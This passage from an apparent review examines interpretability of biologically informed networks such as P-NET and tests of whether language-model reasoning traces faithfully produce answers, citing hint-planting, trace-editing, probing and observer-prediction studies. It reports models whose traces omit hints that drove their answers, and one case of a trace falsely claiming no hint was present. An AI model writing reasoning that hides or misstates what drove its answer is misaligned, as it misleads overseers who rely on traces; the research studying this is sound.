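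Elmarakeby and colleagues therefore ranked the nodes with DeepLIFT, the attribution method that BPNet's developers used. Using an attribution method is normal practice. Wysocka, Wysocki and colleagues (2023), in *A systematic review of biologically-informed deep learning models for cancer*, conclude from 42 studies that such methods remain necessary even when a network's structure resembles the biology. So although P-NET's parts are built in, its explanations are largely post-hoc and subject to the objections to feature attribution.

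A node may also compute something other than what its label describes. Thapa, Kinali and colleagues (2025), in *Strategies to include prior knowledge in omics analysis with deep neural networks*, point out that training adjusts the weights only to improve predictions. A pathway node with 50 member genes may use only two of them. Most genes also belong to several pathways. If a gene belongs to pathways A and B, the model can send its signal through A with a weight of 1 and through B with a weight of 0, or the other way round, and make the same prediction. If the mechanism that matters isn't in the database, the signal will travel through some other pathway, which will then look important.

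### MDM4 in the laboratory

The highest-ranked genes in P-NET included *AR*, *PTEN*, *RB1* and *TP53*, all known to drive prostate cancer. *MDM4* was less expected. Its protein blocks p53, the tumour suppressor that *TP53* encodes. Elmarakeby and colleagues followed it up in several ways:

- Extra copies of *MDM4* were more common in the resistant tumours than in the primary ones.
- In an earlier screen of 17,255 gene constructs, prostate cancer cells that made too much MDM4 resisted enzalutamide, a drug used against advanced disease.
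- When the team disabled *MDM4* with CRISPR in four cell lines, the number of living cells fell by about 50% to 80% over 12 days.
- A drug that blocks MDM4, and also the related protein MDM2, worked better on cells with normal *TP53* than on cells with a mutated copy.

These results make a good case that some prostate cancer cells depend on MDM4, but they are weaker evidence for the network. A simple count of extra gene copies already separated the two groups of tumours, so a biologist could have found *MDM4* without a neural network. The four cell lines in the CRISPR test are closely related. The team also did not run the same experiments on genes with low P-NET scores, so we don't know how much more often a high score leads to a hit. Finally, the experiments tested a gene, so they don't show that any of the pathway nodes above it represents the pathway it is named after.

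### What changes when the network trains again

In *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023) tested how much P-NET's rankings depended on the random weights the network had at the start of training. A number called a seed determines these weights. The published rankings came from one choice of seeds. The researchers retrained the network 50 times on the same data with other seeds.

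All the retrained networks predicted about equally well, and many nodes kept similar scores, but a significant number did not. In each of the last two layers, the node that ranked first in the published network ranked only second in the replicates. DTox, a biologically informed network for predicting drug toxicity, was far less stable. The correlation between the scores from two training runs ranged from −0.98 to 0.98, so some runs ranked nodes in nearly the reverse order of others. The researchers reviewed 25 such models, and only one had been trained repeatedly in its original study.

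The retrained networks all have the same readable labels but rank the labels' importance differently, which is the Rashomon problem within a single architecture. Averaging over many runs makes the ranking more stable, but not necessarily correct.

### When the wiring picks the winners

Biologists have studied some genes and pathways far more than others, so a few nodes in pathway databases have very many connections. Esser-Skala and Fortelny suspected that these nodes would score highly whatever the data contained, and devised two controls.

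For the first, they altered the data so that every gene was mutated and had extra copies in every metastatic tumour, and was normal in every primary one. Each gene now predicted the answer perfectly, so differences between nodes could come only from the network's structure. Clear differences appeared and recurred across 51 training runs.

For the second control, they kept the real gene data but assigned "metastatic" and "primary" to the tumours at random. This left nothing to learn, and predictions on new tumours fell to chance. The nodes still received scores of about the same size as before. Those scores correlated at 0.48 with the scores from the real data, compared with 0.25 for the first control. A biologist who saw only the ranking from the randomly labelled data could not have told that it was meaningless.

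The scores closely followed a node's reachability, the number of other nodes whose signals can reach it, and less closely its number of direct connections. Elmarakeby and colleagues had tried to correct for the bias by dividing the scores of exceptionally well-connected nodes by their number of connections, but Esser-Skala and Fortelny found that some bias remained after that adjustment.

Their own correction puts the real and the shuffled scores on the same scale, averages each over the training runs, and subtracts:

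corrected score = (score with real labels) − (score with shuffled labels)

*AR*, the gene for the androgen receptor, kept a high positive score. *MDM4* also stayed positive, which fits the laboratory results. The score for *TP53* became negative, so its place near the top was due more to the network's connections than to the tumour data.

Other evidence still strongly implicates *TP53* in prostate cancer. The corrected score measures how far a node stands out from its background in this network, and a gene can be important without standing out.

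The researchers then trained P-NET on four cancers (lung, breast, colorectal and prostate). Correlations between the cancers' scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.83 before correction and from −0.02 to 0.47 after it. The researchers take this drop as evidence that the corrected scores are more specific to each disease. It probably is, but subtracting one noisy set of scores from another also lowers correlations, and the true ranking is unknown for all four cancers.

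Simulated data avoid that difficulty, because the researcher decides which genes matter. Miller, Roman and colleagues (2025), a group that includes P-NET's developers, used this approach in *Simulation and empirical evaluation of biologically-informed neural network performance*. They took real mutation data, split the patients at random into two groups and changed how often one gene was mutated in one group. Whenever P-NET predicted the groups better than chance, it ranked the altered gene first. When it did no better than chance, the ranks were uninformative, and more frequently mutated genes tended to rank higher even if they carried no signal.

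This is the best support so far for P-NET's gene rankings, and it comes with the practical rule that a network that can't predict shouldn't be interpreted. By that rule, one of the study's own results needs caution. Using only inherited variants, P-NET predicted poorly even on its training data, yet Miller and colleagues note with approval that it ranked *BRCA2*, a known risk gene, first. The rise of *BRCA2* from 388th to 78th of 4,854 genes is more convincing, because it came when they added inherited variants to the tumour data, where P-NET predicted well.

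The simulations give less support to the pathway nodes, which group genes partly to detect combinations that matter together. In a separate set, Miller and colleagues gave some genes no signal except their correlation with one another. P-NET could learn from these genes with 10,000 samples, but with 1,000, about the size of the original prostate cancer dataset, stronger correlations almost never improved its predictions.

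### Random wiring of equal sparsity

If the biological connections matter, scrambling them should make the network perform worse. The scrambled network must have the same number of connections, because a network with fewer weights is less likely to memorise a small dataset, whatever those weights represent. Elmarakeby and colleagues had shown that P-NET beat a fully connected network with the same number of weights, especially with few patients. But that advantage could come from the biology or from sparse wiring in general, in which each node receives only some of the signals from the previous layer.

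In *Reusability report*, Pedersen, Tesileanu and colleagues (2023) trained 30 P-NET networks with the real connection masks and 30 with shuffled masks. They found that the shuffled networks did significantly worse and concluded that the biological information was important to P-NET's accuracy.

Studies of other models have mostly found the opposite. Li, Hostallero and Emad (2023), in *Interpretable deep learning architectures for improving drug response prediction performance*, tested four models that predict how cancer cells respond to drugs. They replaced each pathway with a random set of genes of the same size. For cell lines that the models had not seen, the performance of three of the four differed by no more than 2% between real and random pathways. The fourth gained up to 15% from real pathways but was much less accurate than the others. A plain fully connected network did best in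 most tests.

Real pathways did help most of the models that represented a drug by its target proteins when the drug was new to them. Li and colleagues traced this to the number of drug targets in the pathways. About 70% of the real pathways contained more targets than random sets of the same size, so they gave the models more information for telling drugs apart. The pathway database therefore contributed useful information, but it did not provide an account of how the drugs work.

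The largest comparison is more recent. Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsity is All You Need*, ran 15 published models with real and with random pathway information, 20 times each on different splits of the data. These are some of the averages:

| Model | Task | Measure | Real pathways | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-NET | Prostate cancer state | AUROC | 0.899 | 0.887 to 0.896 |
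| PINNet | Alzheimer's disease | AUROC | 0.974 | 0.974 |
| PathGNN | Long or short survival | AUROC | 0.693 | 0.687 |
| DeepKEGG | Cancer recurrence | AUROC | 0.892 | 0.897 |
| MPVNN | Cancer survival | C-index | 0.632 | 0.645 |
| PathDNN | Drug sensitivity | R² | 0.801 | 0.806 |

The C-index is the share of patient pairs a model puts in the right order of survival, and R² is the share of the variation it accounts for. The random versions of the last three models did significantly better than the originals. There was no significant difference for the other 12.

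The two findings on P-NET may be compatible. Pedersen and colleagues used one fixed test set of 102 patients and varied only the starting weights, so a small but consistent advantage would show up clearly. Caranzano and colleagues also varied which patients were in the test set, and their results spread by about 0.02 to 0.03, more than the gap they were looking for. Even so, all three of their random versions of P-NET scored slightly below the real one. The two teams also used different measures of accuracy. Reactome's wiring probably gives P-NET a small advantage at most, and nobody seems to have detected any advantage in most models of this type.

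Random wiring had little effect on which genes ranked highest. Of DeepKEGG's 100 highest-ranked features, 21 had known links to tumours when the model used real pathways, compared with 20 when it used random ones. In PINNet, known Alzheimer's genes scored significantly higher than other genes under both kinds of wiring. A list of plausible disease genes is therefore poor evidence that a network's pathways contributed to the result, because that signal comes from the genes themselves.

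### What a label guarantees, and how to check the rest

In a concept bottleneck model, a concept's label guarantees that its value matched human labels at about the reported accuracy on data similar to the training data. In a biologically informed network, a node's label identifies the only genes that can affect it. This is most informative for P-NET's gene nodes, which receive only the gene's own mutations and copy number. A pathway node's label narrows the possible influences to a list of genes, but doesn't show which of them the node uses or what it uses them for.

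To check a concept's meaning, the biologist can change the named feature in the input and leave the rest alone. If she mutates the residues that form the helix-turn-helix, the concept's value should fall. If she instead changes the charge elsewhere on the protein's surface, the value should stay exactly the same. A shift from 0.9 to 0.8 in the second test would expose the leak in the first example, which an accuracy score would not reveal.

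She can check the component's role by changing it. She can set the concept to its true value across a test set and see whether accuracy falls. In P-NET, she could fix a pathway node at its average value, rerun the model on the patients' data, and compare the drop in performance with the drop from fixing other nodes of similar reachability. Without that comparison, a well-connected node would look important because of its connections, which are also why it scores highly.

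*CellGO*, a network for interpreting gene function in particular cell types, scores each pairing of a gene and a GO term by setting the gene's activity to zero and recording how the predicted cell type changes. This intervention is a more direct test than a gradient. But it alters the gene, so on its own it can't show that the neurons named after the GO term compute anything a biologist would recognise as that process.

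## Does written reasoning produce the answer?

P-NET's wiring limits which genes can affect each node, but nothing comparable limits how a language model's answer depends on its reasoning trace. The model writes the trace before the answer, but the answer may depend on the trace, directly on the question, or on both.

Researchers have mostly studied this in general language models, using exam questions and arithmetic, where a changed answer is easy to detect.

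### When a model needs the text

A model may use its trace to do a calculation that it could not do otherwise. Nwadike and colleagues explain that this should happen on hard problems because a model passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token, so it can't work for longer on a token when a problem needs more steps. If the model writes down an intermediate result, the next pass can start from that result. They cite a proof that, for an idealised model, t written steps are enough to carry out any t-step computation.

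Other questions need no intermediate steps. One of their examples is an exam question that asks what the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof is called. The model has either learned the term "appeal to ignorance" or it hasn't, so a paragraph of reasoning before the answer probably doesn't help produce it.

A trace can also be necessary for the answer and still leave out factors that influenced it. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish causal dependence, meaning that the answer depends on the written steps, from completeness, meaning that the steps include every factor that mattered to the answer. They expect a trace to describe only the causally important internal calculations. The tests below mostly measure one of these properties, but researchers have often reported the result as "faithfulness" in general.

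### Planting a hint

The best-known test checks whether the written reasoning is complete. A researcher asks a model a question, then repeats the question with a hint that points to a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and complete reasoning should mention the hint.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues ran an early test on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. They arranged the example questions in the prompt so that the correct option was always in the same position, such as B. The models then often chose B for the new question, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. According to Barez and colleagues, the reasoning traces never mentioned the pattern and gave other reasons for the chosen option, even when it was wrong.

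Those models are now outdated, but in 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested models trained to write long traces, this time adding a hint to the prompt that explicitly gave an answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only about 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases from the same study in which a model wrote that it saw no hints and then gave an answer that depended on one. This is worse than an omission because the trace contains a false statement about the prompt.

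A separate 2025 study by Lindsey and colleagues, which Barez and colleagues also describe, examined the internal activity behind one such trace. The prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that went from 0.8 to 4, but internally it had started from the 4 in the hint and worked backwards to find the 0.8 that would lead there.

Hint tests are becoming less useful as models improve. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out that newer models follow planted hints less often, which leaves fewer switched answers to examine. They call this the vanishing signal problem. They also quote Anthropic's 2025 documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company acknowledged that it had no viable dedicated test of whether the model's reasoning was faithful.

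### What a missing hint does not prove

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that researchers have read too much into these results. A short text can't include everything that influenced a model, so a trace may omit the hint and still describe other parts of the process correctly.

They first reproduced the usual finding on three small open models. In every setting, at least 80% of the traces behind a switched answer did not mention the hint. They then sampled 128 traces per question to see whether the hint would turn up eventually. If c of the n traces that followed the hint also mentioned it, the chance of finding at least one mention among k of them is

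1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For example, if one trace in ten mentions the hint, a reader who sees five has a 50% chance of finding it.

The result depended on the kind of hint. When the prompt attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, one model had a close to 90% chance of mentioning this at least once in 16 traces, while the other two stayed below 50%. When the hint was in the prompt's metadata or consisted of black squares beside an option, sampling more traces from these small models hardly raised the chance of a mention. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise for the professor hint as a sign that the traces are incomplete rather than false. That may be right, but a biologist normally reads only one trace.

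Their next experiment bears more directly on whether the text produces the answer. Let p be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer. They calculated

direct effect = p(hint, original trace) − p(no hint, original trace)

indirect effect = p(no hint, hinted trace) − p(no hint, original trace)

The "hinted trace" is the trace the model wrote after seeing the hint. Suppose p is 0.1 with neither the hint nor the hinted trace, 0.4 with the hint alone, and 0.3 with the hinted trace alone. The direct effect is then 0.3 and the indirect effect 0.2, so the hint influences the answer both directly and through the trace.

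With the professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the traces did not mention the hint. The direct and indirect effects were often similar in size. The hint changed which arguments the model wrote, and those arguments raised the probability of the hinted answer. Such a trace is a cause of the answer, but it omits the hint that led the model to argue for that answer. The pattern was less consistent in larger models. In Qwen3-32B, traces written after a metadata hint made the hinted answer less likely.

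Zaman and Srivastava used another language model to judge whether each trace mentioned the hint. Measured against their own labels, only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. They repeated some comparisons using only traces that contained no hint-related words, and the conclusions held. But their sampling curves depend directly on the judge, which weakens those results.

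### Cutting and altering the trace

Researchers can test causal dependence by changing the trace itself. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used four edits on a model with 175 billion parameters:

- They cut the trace short and asked for the answer immediately. If the answer stayed the same, the missing steps may not have mattered.
- They inserted a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there.
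- They replaced the trace with rows of dots, to see whether the model only needed more tokens in which to compute.
- They reworded the trace, to see whether the exact phrasing held information that a reader would miss.

The dots did not improve accuracy, and rewording the text barely changed it. This is evidence that the model used the text's meaning, at least when the text helped.

How much the reasoning trace helped varied widely by task. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, it raised accuracy from 28% to 43% and changed the answer more than 60% of the time. On easy school science questions, accuracy was 96% with or without the trace, which changed the answer less than 10% of the time. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, the trace changed many answers but raised accuracy only from 42% to 43%.

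Lanham and colleagues also found that, on seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than one with 175 billion. The larger model could probably answer more of the questions directly. On addition problems, larger models relied less on written reasoning, and models relied on it more when the sums were harder. The same model may therefore need its traces for one question and not for another, so it makes little sense to call them faithful or unfaithful in general.

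These results are from 2023, but researchers still use the method. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) applies all four edits to compare traces in different languages. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) tests single steps by slightly changing the numbers in a step and checking whether the model still gives its original answer. It calls steps that affect the answer "true thinking" and steps with little or no effect "decorative".

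An edit test can't detect a cause that the trace omits. In Zaman and Srivastava's experiment, replacing a trace produced with a hint with the original trace often changed the probability of the answer, although neither trace mentioned the hint. Lanham and colleagues also acknowledge that they couldn't check their tests against the model's real process, because they had no independent knowledge of it.

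### Editing a trace changes how the model uses it

*Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, uses the numbers it writes down when adding pairs of three-digit numbers. For 111 + 435, the model typically writes that it adds 400 to get 511, then 30 to get 541, then 5 to get 546. The researchers changed one number in a step, for example from 511 to 611, and looked at what the model wrote next. If it was adding the numbers on the page, it should have written 641 instead of 541.

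Averaged across the steps, the model followed the edit 39.3% of the time. Even at the end, where it only had to copy the sum it had already written, it copied the altered number about half the time and otherwise gave the original. The usual interpretation would be that much of the trace did not help produce the answer.

The researchers then let the model continue writing after an edit, and labelled 60 of the results by hand. In 73.3% of them, the model openly corrected the error. In 3.3%, it carried the error through to a wrong answer. In the rest, it either invented an extra step that led back to the right answer or gave the right answer without acknowledging the conflict. The model often responded to the edit as an error, so its behaviour might not show how it treats an unedited trace.

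Kang and colleagues tested this using the model's attention weights. They recorded attention patterns from ordinary, unedited sums. They then edited a step in other sums and forced the model to use the recorded patterns. These are the results for the second addition in the trace:

| Attention pattern | Model followed the edit |
|---|---|
| Free to change after the edit | 21.1% |
| Fixed to patterns from other edited sums | 14.7% |
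| Fixed to patterns from unedited sums | 73.3% |

The middle row, the control, shows that fixing the attention doesn't by itself make the model follow the edit. The model probably uses the written number normally but shifts its attention elsewhere when that number looks wrong, so editing the number to measure the model's dependence on it also changes that dependence.

Earlier estimates from edited traces may therefore understate how much models use their written reasoning. When a model kept its answer after a step was edited, researchers usually concluded that it had not been using that step, but the edit may have caused it to stop. This applies to the planted mistakes of Lanham and colleagues and to the steps that *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* would class as decorative. In addition, if a model corrects a planted mistake in writing and returns to its original answer, the test counts the trace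 as ignored, even though the written correction may have restored the answer.

Cutting a trace short introduces no error, but it has a similar weakness, because a model that can answer without the trace may still use it when it is there.

The 73.3% result in the table undermines the inference that a model never needed the text if its answer survived the edit. It doesn't affect the hint tests, because those don't alter the trace. Researchers can't apply 73.3% to other studies as a corrected figure, because fixing a model's attention is also an intervention and the result comes from one step of a simple task. At most other steps, the pattern was weaker.

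### When the answer appears inside the model

Another approach is to look for the answer in the model's internal values and see when it first appears. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, gave models small puzzles such as

A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?

The model has to find B before it can find A. The researchers trained linear probes at every position in the text to read the values of A and B from the model's internal activations. They counted a value as available once a probe could read it correctly more than 90% of the time.

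Before Qwen2.5-7B began its trace, the best probe for A was right only 17.9% of the time and the best probe for B 50.5%. During the trace, accuracy rose to at least 97% for both, and B could be decoded first. In eight other models, probes also passed the threshold only after the model had started writing. When a puzzle included an equation irrelevant to the answer, the probes never predicted its value reliably, which suggests that the model didn't compute that value.

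A probe can show that information is present without showing that the model uses it. Kudo and colleagues therefore copied internal values from a run on one puzzle into a run on another. Copying values from the trace could change the final answer to that of the other puzzle, while copying values from the question had little effect. Together, the experiments make a good case that the models computed these answers as they wrote.

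But the puzzles were chosen because they need several steps, and the prompt showed the models exactly how to write those steps out. Kudo and colleagues discuss other work in which a probe could predict answers to sports questions before the trace began. A model can often answer such questions from memory. A linear probe can also miss an answer that the model stores in a more complicated form, so a low score early on doesn't prove that the model had no answer.

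In *From Reasoning to Answer*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) altered internal activity in three distilled DeepSeek R1 models, smaller models trained to imitate the full R1's reasoning. Suppressing the reasoning trace reduced their accuracy on a mathematics test by about 10%, compared with about 5% for the full model.

The researchers then built pairs of nearly identical questions with different answers. In one pair, the model had to choose whether 5 or 6 was the number of sides of a pentagon in the first question and of a hexagon in the second. They copied the internal values at one token of the pentagon trace into the hexagon run. This moved the output by up to about 0.5 on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the answer fully switched.

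This shows that information passes from the trace to the answer. However, Zhang and colleagues made the swap in a concluding phrase, where the model states its result, so the experiment is better evidence that the model copies its answer from the trace's conclusion than that the earlier steps produced that conclusion.

*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) compares the internal features active when a model answers directly with those active when it reasons first. Removing the features common to both had a large effect whether or not the model reasoned first. Removing the features active only during reasoning added nothing to that effect. This is consistent with the model reaching its answer in much the same way with or without written reasoning, but some of the information in the shared features could still come from that reasoning.

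### Using explanations to predict other answers

The tests described so far examine whether the written reasoning causes the answer. Mayne and colleagues instead test whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next, and their results are the most encouraging yet. If a model says it diagnosed heart disease because of a patient's age, that explanation should help an observer predict its answer for a similar but younger patient.

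They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were among the leading models in late 2025. The questions came from seven datasets, on subjects such as diabetes, income and moral dilemmas. For each question, the researchers found a related one that usually differed in one or two features. Five other language models acted as observers. Each saw the first question and the model's answer, and predicted its answer to the related question, once with the explanation and once without. The score is

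gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If observers are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20 = 30%, which means the explanation removes 30% of their errors.

Every model's explanations helped the observers, with gains from 11% to 37%. The results were similar when the observers read reasoning traces instead of explanations written for users. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable, because models don't always give the same answer twice. An observer who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would have gained 78%, compared with 36% for observers who read its explanations.

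The researchers also replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, such as Claude 4.5 instead of GPT-5. The gain consistently fell, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points depending on the model family, which suggests that models have some information about their own decisions that others lack. But the substitutes kept about nine-tenths of the gain, so most of what helped the observers was available to any capable model that saw the question and the answer.

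Despite the average gains, about 5% to 15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, a self-driving car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, on the principle that it should not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. Across all the models, the gain was only 6% on moral dilemmas, compared with 43% on the diabetes dataset.

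### How a useful explanation can omit a cause

An explanation can score well on this test and still leave out something that affected the answer. Suppose every patient record begins with the name of a specialist heart clinic, which makes a model more likely to diagnose heart disease. The model's explanation mentions the patient's age and chest pain, which also affect its answers, but not the clinic. If the related questions change the age and the pain but keep the clinic's name, an observer who reads the explanation will predict the answers well without discovering that the name matters.

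The test can only detect causes that differ between the two questions, so to find the clinic's influence, a researcher would have to suspect it and remove the clinic's name from one of them. Zaman and Srivastava similarly argue that a trace may contain enough information to predict the answer without mentioning a planted hint.

A good score also doesn't show that the text produced the answer. Mayne and colleagues varied whether the model gave its explanation before or after its answer. An explanation written afterwards can't have caused the answer, but it may still accurately describe how the model decides.

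### A forecaster trained on traces

A trace may contain useful information that no reader would find in its sentences. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (Levy, Goldberg and Stickland, 2026) describes a model trained to extract it. This behaviour forecaster reads one question with a target model's trace and answer, then predicts how likely the target is to repeat its answer if asked again and how much removing each part of the question would change that answer.

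To get training data, the researchers ran the target ten times on each question and ten more times on each version with a part removed. The forecaster began as a copy of the target and learned to predict the results from a single trace. The researchers compared it with two leading general models that read the same traces as ordinary text. The table shows how well each model ranked the cases when the target was Qwen3.5-2B. A score of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0 means no relation.

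| Reader of the trace | Effect of removing part of the question | Chance of repeating the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trained forecaster | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.42 | 0.22 |

The forecaster was much better at predicting how stable an answer was and used less than a ten-thousandth of the computing power. Levy and colleagues conclude that traces carry information about future behaviour that ordinary reading misses.

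Their own figures support this for only one of the two tasks. They also trained a forecaster on the question and answer, without the trace, for another target model, OLMo-3-7B-Think. Its score for predicting repeated answers fell from 0.57 to 0.32, so the trace clearly mattered there. Its score for predicting the effect of removing part of the question fell only from 0.72 to 0.71. Levy and colleagues describe both drops as substantial, but the second is tiny, which means the forecaster hardly needed the trace to predict which parts of a question the target relied on.

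They also adapted the forecaster to predict whether an answer depended on a planted hint. It scored 0.80, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.77 from reading only the prompt, trace and answer. A careful reader who can see the hint may therefore be fairly good at spotting its influence.

Mayne and colleagues' observer test uses prediction to measure what a reader can learn from an explanation's meaning. Levy and colleagues' forecaster predicts behaviour from any pattern in the tokens, whether or not the pattern means anything to a person. A biologist could use the forecaster to identify an unstable answer, but not to learn the reason for that answer. The forecaster also needs training data for each target model, and it did poorly on some new kinds of question until the researchers trained it further.

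### What each test can establish

The tests measure different properties, so a trace can pass one and fail another. Zaman and Srivastava took traces that had failed the hint test and replaced them with dots. In many settings, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases, so those traces had contributed to the answer even though they omitted the hint.

| Test | What passing shows | What it leaves open |
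|---|---|---|
| Plant a hint and check whether the trace mentions it | The trace includes one known influence on the answer | Whether it includes influences that nobody planted, and whether the written steps contributed to the answer |
| Cut or alter the trace and see whether the answer changes | The answer can depend on the text | Whether the text omits a cause; if the answer stays the same, whether the edit itself made the model stop using the text |
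| Use probes to find when the answer becomes readable | The answer first becomes readable while the model is writing | Whether the model held it earlier in a form the probe can't read, and whether it uses what the probe reads |
| Alter internal activity at the trace | Information passes from the trace to the answer | Whether the earlier steps produced the conclusion, and whether the model works the same way when left alone |
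| Give an observer the explanation and test predictions on related questions | The explanation contains useful information about how the model decides | Causes that stay the same across the questions, and whether the text helped to produce the answer |
| Train a forecaster on traces | The forecaster's input contains patterns that predict behaviour | How much of the information comes from the trace, and whether its sentences are a true account of the model |

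## Do biological reasoning models use the evidence they cite?

A biological reasoning model is easier to test than a general language model answering an exam question, because it receives its evidence in separate pieces that a researcher can change one at a time. Fang and colleagues tested six models this way in October 2026. Before that, developers had mostly taken accuracy as a sign that their models used the biological data.

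| Model | Biological data | Accompanying text | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioReason | Evo 2 embeddings of two DNA sequences | Chromosome, gene and pathway | Name the disease |
| BioReason-Pro | ESM3 embedding of a protein | GO-GPT's terms, InterPro entries, organism | Assign GO terms |
| ChatNT | Embedding of a DNA sequence | Nothing specific to the sequence | Detect splice sites and promoters |
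| Prot2Text-V2 | ESM2 embedding of a protein | Protein name and taxon | Describe the function |
| CellWhisperer | Embedding of a cell's gene activity | In some prompts, a list of active genes | Name the cell type |
| Cell2Sentence-Scale | A cell's genes, listed from most to least active | A list of possible cell types | Name the cell type |

Only BioReason and BioReason-Pro write a reasoning trace before they answer. The other four serve as a comparison.

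### Shuffling one input

In the first test, Fang and colleagues shuffled the letters in each of the two DNA sequences given to BioReason. This kept each sequence's length and composition but destroyed its meaning, including the mutation. They recomputed the Evo 2 embeddings and left the text unchanged. BioReason's accuracy on 1,449 disease questions was 0.847 with both the real and the shuffled DNA.

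The shuffle changed 101 answers, or 7.0%. Running the original prompt twice never changed an answer, so shuffling the DNA must have caused these changes. But 35 correct answers became wrong, 36 wrong answers became correct, and 30 wrong answers changed to different wrong ones. BioReason's answers therefore depended slightly on the DNA, but this didn't make them more accurate. Removing the gene's name from the text hurt accuracy far more.

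BioReason-Pro gave a similar result on 14,102 human proteins. Shuffling the amino acids before ESM3 processed them changed the weighted F score from 0.855 to 0.856. The set of GO terms changed for 46.8% of proteins, usually by only a few terms, and improved about as often as it got worse. On 91 proteins that UniProt had added since the model's release, shuffling changed the score from 0.685 to 0.682.

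### Two proteins in one prompt

The second test uses only real inputs, because a shuffled protein is unlike anything in nature. It creates an "evidence conflict" by combining inputs from two proteins, genomes or cells in one prompt.

Suppose proteins A and B both belong to the basic helix-loop-helix family. A binds DNA, while B has lost the amino acids it would need. The family name alone can't tell them apart. The test then runs as follows:

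1. The researchers give BioReason-Pro each protein's complete record. They keep the pair only if the model assigns a DNA-binding term to A and none to B.
2. They build a new prompt from A's ESM3 embedding, A's InterPro entries and B's list of terms from GO-GPT. Both proteins come from the same organism, so that line stays the same.
3. If the answer contains "DNA binding" or a more specific version of it, the model has followed A. Otherwise it has followed B.
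4. They repeat the test with the proteins' roles reversed.

The reversal matters because a model might drop the DNA-binding term whenever its inputs conflict, and so seem to follow GO-GPT in only one direction.

Fang and colleagues built 378 such conflicts from 189 pairs of proteins that differed in DNA binding, enzyme activity or targeting to a part of the cell. BioReason-Pro's answer followed GO-GPT in 99.7% of them, even though the embedding and the InterPro entries both came from the other protein.

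Most of these pairs relied on a missing annotation, so protein B might bind DNA without anyone having recorded it. The researchers therefore built another 106 conflicts from proteins that experiments had shown to lack the function. When both GO-GPT's terms and the InterPro entries came from B, the answer followed that text in 98.1% of cases.

GO-GPT works from the protein's sequence, so BioReason-Pro's answer depends on the sequence indirectly. But GO-GPT finishes before the reasoning begins. A biologist who reads BioReason-Pro's argument from domains to function would not learn that the prompt already contained the function and that the domains had almost no effect on the answer.

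Researchers tested BioReason by combining DNA from one question with gene and pathway text from another. The model's predicted disease matched the text in 97.9% of the 1,216 cases where the two conflicted.

### Was the ignored input worth using?

An input that has no effect may simply have held nothing useful. Fang and colleagues trained linear probes on the embeddings to check this.

Only 165 of the 1,449 BioReason questions, from six genes, could test whether a model uses DNA. In the other 1,284, questions with the same text always had the same disease as the answer, so a program could score perfectly without any DNA. On the 165, a probe on the Evo 2 embeddings was right 73.6% of the time, compared with 70.8% for a program that picked the most common disease for each text.

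The difference amounts to about five questions and came mainly from one gene, *PRNP*, which accounted for 98 of the 165 questions and on which the probe scored 0.855. The probe must have been right on only about 56% of the other 67. These embeddings contained little information beyond what was in the text, so a flaw in the benchmark partly explains why BioReason didn't rely on them.

The evidence for BioReason-Pro is stronger. The researchers took 540 proteins from 140 families whose members differed in one of three properties. They tested how well a probe could separate the members of a family, using either ESM3's own output or the projected version that the language model receives. The scores are AUROCs:

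| Property | Probe on ESM3's output | Probe on the projected version | BioReason-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enzyme activity | 0.766 | 0.713 | 0.729 |
| Organelle targeting | 0.898 | 0.921 | 0.890 |
| DNA binding | 0.830 | 0.898 | 0.736 |

The gap is wide only for DNA binding, and that comparison uses just 109 proteins. The probe also had an easier task, because it learned one property at a time while BioReason-Pro has to choose from the whole ontology. Stronger evidence comes from a probe given both GO-GPT's output and the ESM3 embedding, which beat GO-GPT alone on all three properties. The embedding therefore contained information that GO-GPT's terms lacked.

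To check whether the text duplicated the embeddings, Fang and colleagues removed parts of it and shuffled the sequences again. The sequences still contributed little in either model. This suggests that the models failed to use the data, although both had always received the text in training, so a prompt without it was unfamiliar to them.

### Checking traces against inputs

BioReason usually begins its trace by naming the mutated letter, the step most likely to depend on the DNA. Fang and colleagues collected traces for 145 questions on pathways that the model had not trained on.

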